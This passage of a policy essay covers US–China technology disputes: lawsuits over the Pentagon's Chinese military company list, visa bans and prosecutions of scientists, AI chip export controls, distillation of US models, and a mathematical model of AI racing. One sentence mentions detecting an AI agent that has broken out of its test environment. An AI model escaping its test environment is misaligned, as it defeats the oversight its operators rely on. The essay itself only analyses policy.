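On 14 August 2026 that court gave DJI a partial victory. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, accepted the Pentagon's evidence that DJI receives state help. China's main planning agency had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", and according to a news article, such centres get tax breaks and subsidies of 5 to 15 million yuan. DJI denied receiving anything through the scheme, but the court thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had.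 This is weak evidence of a military role, since 1,636 companies had the same status. DJI claimed that Volkswagen and Nissan were among them, and the court replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company first.

The court did not accept the finding that DJI "contributes" to the defence industrial base. The Pentagon had blacked out everything in that part of its report except the heading, and Friedman had relied instead on other evidence and on arguments from the government's lawyers. Garcia sent the question back to him, and he may now read the classified version. The appeals court did not decide the larger question of whether the law requires a separate contribution. Both sides agreed that it does, so the judges assumed so. If a later court disagrees, meeting any one of the criteria will be enough, and Hesai's point about Volvo will become much harder to answer.

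Hesai won its appeal on procedural grounds four days later. Garcia (2026) wrote in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon should have warned the company, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before deciding. Garcia took these requirements from cases about foreign terrorist organisations. DJI had also complained that it got no warning, but it argued that the listing had shut it out of its trade almost entirely, which was implausible for the market leader. Hesai argued instead that it had lost the right to compete for government contracts, which was plainly true. The court did not rule on the evidence about the industrial zones, and it left Hesai's listing in place while the Pentagon reconsiders.

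### The 2026 list and the WuXi AppTec case

By then the Pentagon had issued a new list. It had published a version in February 2026 and withdrawn it about an hour later without explanation. The 8 June version names 188 entities, up from 47 on the first list in 2021. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List* (2026), the Pentagon added 65 entities, 48 of them subsidiaries of companies already listed, and removed ten that it found did not operate in the United States. The February version seemed to drop two large memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, but both are on the June list.

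The additions include two of China's main AI developers, Alibaba and Baidu. The Pentagon added Tencent, another large developer, in 2025. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* reports that the Pentagon's published reason for listing Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD was their affiliation with China's industry ministry. That ministry oversees most of Chinese industry, so the affiliation does little to distinguish these three from other Chinese companies.

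WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes medicines for other drug companies, sued within days of being added to the list. The Pentagon said that a state-owned aircraft maker owned 5.32 percent of WuXi. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Pentagon had misread its source. An investment fund linked to the aircraft maker had put 5.32 percent of its own money into WuXi shares. By WuXi's calculation, those shares amounted to about 0.001 percent of the company.

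The Pentagon also said that WuXi had conducted drug studies with universities supervised by the state defence-industry agency, and one with a PLA hospital. But the Chinese government table it cited named WuXi or a subsidiary only as an outside laboratory. The applicants were mostly international drug companies, and the applicant for one study, at a hospital linked to Peking University, was the University of Michigan. Boasberg wrote that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan, "a member of the Big Ten", a Chinese military company.

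Boasberg blocked the listing on 7 August, and the Pentagon removed WuXi in November. The official notice reserves the right to list it again on other grounds, according to Global Times' *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*. Before the ruling, customers had cancelled contracts and moved work to competitors, in some cases to protect their federal funding. WuXi's revenue still rose 39 percent in the first half of 2026, but the company was listed for only the last three weeks of that period.

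The Pentagon has also removed companies from its list without a court ruling. In December 2024 it dropped the chip-equipment maker AMEC, which had sued, and the investment firm IDG Capital, which had not, according to Asia Financial's *US Cuts China Chip Firm From 'Military Ties' List After Lawsuit*. Judges have deferred heavily to the Pentagon's judgment about which ties are dangerous. Most of its defeats since Xiaomi have come from careless reading, missing explanations or a refusal to hear the company first. It can correct all of these without narrowing the list.

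### The DeepSeek case

The evidence against DeepSeek looks stronger because the PLA wants its models. In 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain restricted American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. The official also said that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, a count Reuters could not verify.

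In December 2025, nine Republican committee chairs asked Hegseth to put DeepSeek on the 1260H list. Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge War Department to List Chinese Tech Firms Including DeepSeek* (2025) reports that their letter cited PLA requests from April to October 2025 for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and the use of those models in police video surveillance. The article also cites the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, as saying that DeepSeek has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan.

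A signed contract would be much better evidence of cooperation than a request, but only if DeepSeek is the supplier. Contractors can adapt DeepSeek's open-weight models for the PLA without the company's knowledge, and the 150 mentions could include many such cases or none. To show cooperation, officials would need evidence that DeepSeek adapted a model for a military unit, gave the PLA access to unreleased models, or knowingly gave it users' data.

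To list DeepSeek under Section 1260H, the Pentagon would first have to find that the company operates in the United States. Its online service has American users, which might count as operating there "indirectly". The Pentagon would find it hard to prove an affiliation from downloads alone, since "close formal or informal association" implies some relationship between the two sides. After the WuXi ruling, it would also have to describe that relationship accurately.

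PLA use of a company's product is not among the specific criteria for a fusion contributor. The Pentagon would have a stronger case if it found a subsidy, a research project with the industry ministry or an office in a fusion zone, and a successful Chinese technology company may well have one of these. PLA use would matter more at the next step, which is deciding whether the company contributes to the defence industrial base. Under Friedman's reasoning about DJI, which the appeals court did not adopt, actual military use would count even if it went against the maker's wishes. By that reasoning, any Chinese company that publishes a good open-weight model risks becoming a contributor to that base.

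The PLA has used an American model in the same way. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They had further trained one of Meta's open-weight Llama models on about 100,000 military dialogue records to make a chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it had no practical way to stop them. Days later Meta allowed American defence agencies and contractors to use Llama.

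The PLA's use of DeepSeek's models does not prove that DeepSeek cooperated with it, since the PLA has used Meta's models too. DeepSeek could still have cooperated, because the Communist Party can put pressure on a company in Hangzhou that it cannot put on Meta. But the case against DeepSeek needs evidence other than the PLA's downloads of its models.

A committee of several US agencies approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, along with more than 100 other organisations, but by June 2026 the Commerce Department had added none of them. The Straits Times reports that the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Officials had also picked out companies that sell drones and robot dogs to the Chinese military. Trade diplomacy therefore kept some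 firms with clear military customers off the list while the Pentagon was blacklisting Alibaba for its link to a ministry. Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but the PLA could keep using the models it has already downloaded.

### Proclamation 10043

Trump signed Proclamation 10043 on 29 May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. It exempts undergraduates, permanent residents and people in fields that officials consider harmless. By early September, the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. Joe Biden kept the proclamation throughout his term.

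The US government has not published the list of institutions covered by the visa ban. Brunner and Weinstein thought the ban applied only to the Seven Sons of National Defence, the universities closest to the arms industry. On that assumption, CSET researchers estimated that it covered 3,000 to 5,000 students. That was about 1 percent of all Chinese students in the United States, but about 20 percent of those enrolling each year in STEM graduate programmes.

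This test is looser than the one for companies because past attendance is enough. A consular officer can refuse a machine-learning student who earned a bachelor's degree at Beihang University and never worked on anything military. American courts almost never review visa refusals, so the student has little chance of challenging the decision in court, as WuXi did.

### The China Initiative and its effects on scientists

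The Justice Department's China Initiative grew out of the same worry, but it used ordinary criminal law and did not require a link to military-civil fusion. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Prosecutors also used it against academics accused of not declaring Chinese jobs or funding. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. A month later prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because he had not been required to disclose the ties at issue.

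Journalists at MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants under the Justice Department's China Initiative by late 2021. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants were in China, where American courts could not reach them. The department closed the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who announced the closure, denied that prosecutors had been biased but said the programme had created a harmful impression of bias.

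Yu Xie and colleagues studied its effects in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They traced scientists' moves through the affiliations on published papers and found that 2,621 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2021, up from 900 in 2010. About two-thirds of the 2021 group went to China. In their survey of 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists at American universities, about 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, 61 percent had considered leaving, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for them.

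The survey may overstate the fear, because frightened people had more reason to answer it. Departures were also rising before 2018, as Chinese universities offered better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted the later years. The initiative probably accelerated an existing trend.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn and colleagues, has a stronger design. It used researchers' CVs to compare ethnically Chinese students with others before and after relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States also fell, by 2 to 6 percent. All of the student losses came before Proclamation 10043, so general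 hostility caused much of the damage without a formal ban.

### Broad lists and research ties

Supporters of broad lists argue that the PLA has many suppliers. CSET found that the United States has not sanctioned most of the newer companies selling AI to the PLA, so a list limited to traditional arms makers would miss them. A contractor can also change its name or pass work to a partner, and officials who wait for proof of each sale can act only after it has happened.

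A label that covers a missile maker, a battery company and (for five months) a contract drug laboratory does little to help an American university choose a research partner. The university can avoid every listed company and lose good partners, or it can start to ignore the list. CSET recommends judging each tie on evidence so that harmless and useful collaborations can continue. This would take more analysts than the present approach, and the WuXi report suggests that the Pentagon does not have enough careful analysts.

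AI safety research is exposed to this problem because it depends on leading universities. Tsinghua University is one of the PLA's AI suppliers, but one of its professors, Andrew Yao, has helped convene the main series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists on catastrophic AI risks. A ban on working with any PLA supplier would exclude Tsinghua. Even if Tsinghua were added to the Entity List, Americans could still read and cite its published papers, since export rules do not cover published research, but they might need a licence to send it unpublished technical work. The size of the loss to safety research is unknown because the studies of departing scientists do not report on safety researchers separately.

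Exempting everything called safety research would be too broad. The PLA has paid a civilian university to study uncertainty in AI systems, and methods for making models more reliable can also improve the reliability of weapons. The case is stronger for exempting narrower work, such as detecting when an AI agent has broken out of its test environment, because an escaped American agent could attack Chinese networks as easily as American ones.

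## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US government to send the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, including universities and online shopping companies. This is simpler than blacklisting companies for helping the PLA, which requires officials to link each company to the PLA, often on thin evidence. The chip controls have probably held back Chinese AI more than any other American measure, though restricted chips have still reached China, and both Biden and Trump have rewritten the rules.

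### Why the controls cover the whole country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. BIS could already refuse licences for sales to the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). But a PLA unit can order chips through a shell company, and a civilian laboratory can buy them honestly and train a model that the PLA later downloads. If officials cannot tell military buyers from civilian ones, they can still restrict the chip for both. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* (2025), from the conservative think tank American Compass, takes this reasoning furthest. It treats every advanced AI chip sold to China as support for the Chinese military, because the chip either goes to the PLA or strengthens a leading AI developer.

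Fusion was one motive for the rule, and keeping a technological lead was another. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. That aim would justify a ban even if China had no fusion policy. It also gives Chinese officials some grounds for saying that the controls target their whole economy.

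Earlier in 2022, CSET had found that the PLA was ordering AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea. Its researchers warned that either cracking down on the PLA's suppliers or banning AI chip sales to all of China could harm American interests. One danger of a ban was that Chinese customers who had preferred Nvidia would instead fund the development of a Chinese rival.

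### How the controls work

The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on how fast they calculate and one on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, so slow connections hinder training. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the originals. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

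BIS closed this gap a year later in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also need one for some weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a designer could otherwise split one powerful chip into several small ones.

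The TPP figures below are calculated from the speeds that Nvidia and AMD publish. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

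Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. Its TPP is well below the main limit, but it reads memory faster than an H100. Memory speed often matters more than calculating speed when a trained model is answering users, so TPP greatly understates how well the H20 runs models.

TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, so a licence requirement that covered only exports from the United States would have little effect. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. TSMC depends on American machines and design software, so it needs permission to ship restricted chips to China. In 2023 BIS also used the rule to stop foreign factories from making chips for two Chinese designers and their subsidiaries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products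 and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

Chip manufacturers do not always know who their real customers are. In 2024 analysts found TSMC-made parts inside an AI processor from Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. BIS now requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 it removed some of the ways they could rebut this presumption for Chinese designers.

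### The AI Diffusion Rule and the sale of the H20 and H200

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended licensing requirements for AI chips to almost the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also created the first export control on the parameters of the most capable closed AI models. It left 18 close allies largely free to buy chips and capped imports for most other countries. Countries such as India and Switzerland resented being in the second group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce the framework.

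Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. A month later Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Such a payment does not keep chips from the PLA, so the deal made it harder to argue that the controls were purely about security.

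In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences, and they now judge each application separately. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The AMD MI325X falls just inside both limits and Nvidia's B200 is well outside them. Sellers must also meet several conditions:

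- The chip is already on sale in the United States.
- Exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the product to China are no more than half of those to American customers.
- The buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from every shipment before it leaves.

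The applicant must also certify that the sale does not break existing bans on military users and list remote users in China and seven other places. These checks depend on a distinction between civilian and military buyers that the 2022 rule treated as unworkable. If civil-military fusion makes the two inseparable, a Chinese buyer's promises about its customers provide little assurance. The new policy is easier to defend on other grounds, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips or funding Nvidia's research.

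The policy also gave Chinese companies some chance of getting H200s if they applied in China, but oddly, BIS still presumed that it would refuse the same chips to their subsidiaries abroad.

### Overseas subsidiaries and rented computing power

Many of those subsidiaries had been buying chips anyway. The 2023 revision required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was located. But BIS had moved part of this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, and when it stopped enforcing that rule, some sellers assumed that the older restriction had lapsed too. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that the restriction still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains. By then hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad, according to one industry source cited in The Next Web's *US moves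 to close the loophole*. The guidance allowed data centres to keep using the chips they already had.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. A developer in Hangzhou could train a model on chips in Malaysia without owning or importing them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there were serving Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Renting appeared to be legal because BIS had advised companies that providing computing power was a service, and that its rules covered only goods, software and technology.

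On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against large-scale renting of AI chips. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect three days later. It requires suppliers to have a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The limit is 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), equal to about 760 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each.

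DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same work would take about five months on 760 H100s running continuously. V3 dates from 2024, and leading developers now use far more computing power. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips abroad for experiments and small models, but not enough to train a leading model quickly.

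BIS counts together data centres that share work or resources, so a landlord cannot avoid the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. That would work poorly for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for answering users' questions. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, are exempt. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images or software, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

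The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports with BIS. Data centres that were already renting above the limit to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS has promised to judge applications one by one but has not published the criteria, so it could end up refusing nearly all applications or approving nearly all of them.

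The legal basis for BIS's restrictions on remote access to AI chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The bill passed the House but had not become law. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already banned some remote chip rentals. This contradicts its earlier advice and exposes data centres to penalties for business they thought was legal.

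BIS also announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. Days earlier, Huang had resigned from Nvidia over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He returned later that month after Trump lobbied for him.

### China's countermeasures

China has answered chip controls with controls on minerals. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment and restricted the fast memory that AI chips use. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three have uses in electronics or weapons, and China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. In April 2025, during the trade war over Trump's tariffs, China also began to require export licences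 for several rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and fighter aircraft. Some car factories in other countries had to stop production.

In October 2025 China adopted a version of the foreign direct product rule. It announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It would review applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. Chinese officials had learned from the American rules that a country can control goods made abroad if it supplies something the manufacturers cannot replace.

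Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in South Korea at the end of that month, and China suspended the October rules and its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. According to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, the truce depended on a tacit agreement that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

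The two governments extended their one-year truce by two months on 9 November 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). The rule on remote access came out a week later, days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule broke an understanding between the two leaders, and the ministry threatened countermeasures.

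But on 24 November the ministry extended its expiring suspension of the minerals ban until 10 January. China could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, so its restraint was deliberate. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, as saying that China was having "some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted. Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a quarrel, since the Communist Party will choose its leadership in 2027. China's restraint may not last if BIS enforces the rule strictly.

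China has also discouraged its companies from buying the chips that Trump agreed to sell. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then pressed companies to avoid it. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In January 2026 China reportedly told customs officers to block the H200, though the government later let some companies apply for it. According to McFaul and Bresnick, recent guidance also aims to limit Chinese AI developers' use of foreign chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on Chinese chips.

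This policy makes sense only if China expects its own chips to improve. Huawei has said its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Chinese chipmakers still lack the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, because the Dutch government has never allowed their export to China. They also struggle to get enough fast memory. Each new American restriction nevertheless gives them more customers. The day after the November rule, shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, two AI developers, fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent.

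### Evidence on computing power and smuggling

China's shortage of computing power is the best evidence that the controls work. Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power, whereas before the controls China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the controls' effect, because American companies have since increased their spending so much that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

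China has made up for part of the shortage by renting chips remotely. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told Mint that even half-hearted enforcement of the new rule would make a considerable difference.

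Figures in *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investor website that relays ABC News and other outlets, allow a rough estimate of that difference. China was on course to have the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and to add 1.3 million in 2027, about half of them through remote access. If the November rule stopped all of that new renting and nothing replaced it, China would end 2027 with the equivalent of about 2.35 million H100s instead of 3 million, a loss of just over a fifth. The loss would be larger if existing rentals also ended. The article also reports that several Chinese developers are stretching the time between releases from six months to a year or more. This could be an early effect of the rule, but two or three weeks is a short time to change a release schedule, and older shortages may explain the delays better.

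Researchers at CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, and that no single company could stop it. Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, which build and sell servers containing them. The Institute for Progress expected smuggling to supply 7 percent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. If renting becomes harder, smuggling will become more profitable.

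Legal sales of the H200 had little effect at first. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that Washington had approved small numbers for Chinese customers but that it had not yet earned anything from them. The Chinese government was discouraging purchases, and Chinese developers could rent better chips abroad, so low sales are not evidence that they had no use for the H200. The American cap would allow much larger sales. For every million H200s sold in the United States, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China, which would add almost 30 percent to the computing power that China is expected to have at the end of 2026.

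### Evidence on the Chinese military

The controls were meant mainly to keep advanced chips from the PLA, but its procurement notices show that the PLA still wants them. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reported finding hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware from 2023 to 2026. In July 2024, a unit seeking supercomputer time required its supplier to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s, a restricted chip, to model electromagnetic and infrared signals with the help of DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another request, in July 2025, was for a server with H20s to run simulations.

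These are requests, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess from their documents how many American chips the PLA uses. Many of the notices require Chinese technology instead. A study by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, found the A100 in 177 procurement records. It concluded that the controls had caused failed tenders and supplier shortages but had not cut the PLA off. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, so the numbers in such documents are tiny.

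Nvidia is right about scale, but a laboratory does not need 100,000 chips to simulate how a missile looks on radar. Sixteen H100s are about 2 percent of the November rule's limit, and a smuggler could fit them into two servers. Export controls are unlikely to stop purchases that small. They can do more to limit the PLA indirectly, by slowing the companies whose models it uses. McFaul and Bresnick also make this argument, pointing out that DeepSeek and other civilian companies, not the government, develop China's best models. On this view, the whole-country approach is right mainly because the PLA depends on civilian AI developers, and less because some military buyers are hidden.

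### Distillation

Chip controls do not stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger model. This may save much of the computing power and research that the stronger model required. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs of distillation by DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick note similar reports about other leading Chinese developers, whose models the PLA also wants.

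Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in breach of its terms. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with the three companies and campaigns for chip controls.

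Even if the numbers are accurate, they are a poor measure of how much each company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a small part of the data behind a leading model, although well-chosen answers to hard problems can have a disproportionate effect. MiniMax's total is large enough to have shaped how its models write code and use tools.

A developer that distils another company's model still needs chips to generate questions, train on the answers and serve its users, so distillation weakens the case for chip controls less than it may seem. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model parameters would not have prevented distillation, which requires a model's answers, not its parameters. American developers are left to detect the fake accounts used for distillation, and they compete for customers who dislike identity checks.

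This also creates a safety risk, because a model trained on Claude's answers to programming questions can acquire much of Claude's skill without learning to refuse dangerous requests, unless its developer adds that training. If the developer then publishes the parameters, nobody can correct the omission in copies people have already downloaded.

### Whether a larger lead makes AI safer

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead gives the United States time to be careful. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI with more attention to its risks. A developer that is a year ahead can test a model for three months and still be first, while one that is only a month ahead may feel it has to skip the tests. In at least one mathematical model of an AI race, a large lead makes the leader more cautious.

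Delaying Chinese AI development could help even if American companies did not use the extra time to be more careful. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, and a published model with strong cyber skills is available to any criminal with enough hardware to run it. If such models arrive a few months later, banks and hospitals have more time to use American models to find and repair flaws in their software. This requires defenders to get access to the American models in time.

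The argument that a lead over China allows more caution is weaker, because American developers mostly fear each other. A lead over DeepSeek gives OpenAI no extra time to test a model if Anthropic or Google is about to release a better one. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for new models within 30 days of release, when China had far less computing power. A lead therefore makes caution less risky for the country as a whole, but somebody still has to require it of the companies.

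Critics of the controls worry more about their effect on cooperation. Because AI depends on chips, China can easily see a ban on them as a threat, which deepens the security dilemma. The November rule came out just before the two governments were due to discuss AI safety, and NDTV Profit suggested that the chip dispute might affect those talks. The controls also push China to build a separate chip industry. Once it has one, the United States will have less to offer or threaten in negotiations.

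A separate industry would also make an agreement harder to check. Any treaty that limited the training of very powerful models would probably depend on counting chips, since data centres are easier to find than software. American companies' sales records would be a useful start, but they omit smuggled chips and those that Huawei designs and SMIC makes. The November rule, however, requires data centres in third countries to identify their customers, and a future agreement would need the same information.

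China's behaviour in November 2026 suggests that export controls do not make cooperation impossible. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen within days of the new rule, and China kept the truce. Both leaders seem able to treat chips as one dispute among several, but they have treated them mainly as a trade issue. The United States has exchanged access to chips for a share of Nvidia's revenue and held back restrictions in return for a steady supply of minerals. It has not publicly offered access in return for a Chinese commitment on AI safety, such as testing models for dangerous cyber skills before publishing them. Such an offer would be worth less each time Washington relaxed the controls for another reason.

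## A mathematical model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a mathematical version of the argument that a longer lead lets a developer be more careful. It calculates how careful a team can be without losing the race when it knows that a rival is close behind. Nobody can measure the model's quantities for the United States and China, so it cannot be used to estimate how dangerous their competition is. It is more useful for working out which changes would make a race safer.

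### How the model works

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff depends on the result:

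- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. The follower can let the leader win, which gives it 1 − e with probability s, or s(1 − e) on average. Or it can cut its own precautions until its score is just higher than the leader's. Because it starts Δ behind, its safety must then be slightly below s − Δ, and so is its expected payoff. Undercutting the leader is worthwhile if

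s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it gives these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 percent |
| 0.2 | 1 | None |

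The leader wins in all three cases, but the threat of being overtaken is enough to make it take risks.

The leader's safety depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so a policy that increases both may not improve it. For example, if chip controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

### More teams and more information

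Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/3 in a race of two but only μ/6 in a race of five, so the leader of the larger race has less room for precautions.

The paper's most surprising result concerns information. The table shows the average risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the first column of results, capabilities range up to 2, so skill can matter more than cutting corners on safety. In the second, they range only up to 0.5, so a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

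| What each team knows | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0 percent | 50 percent |
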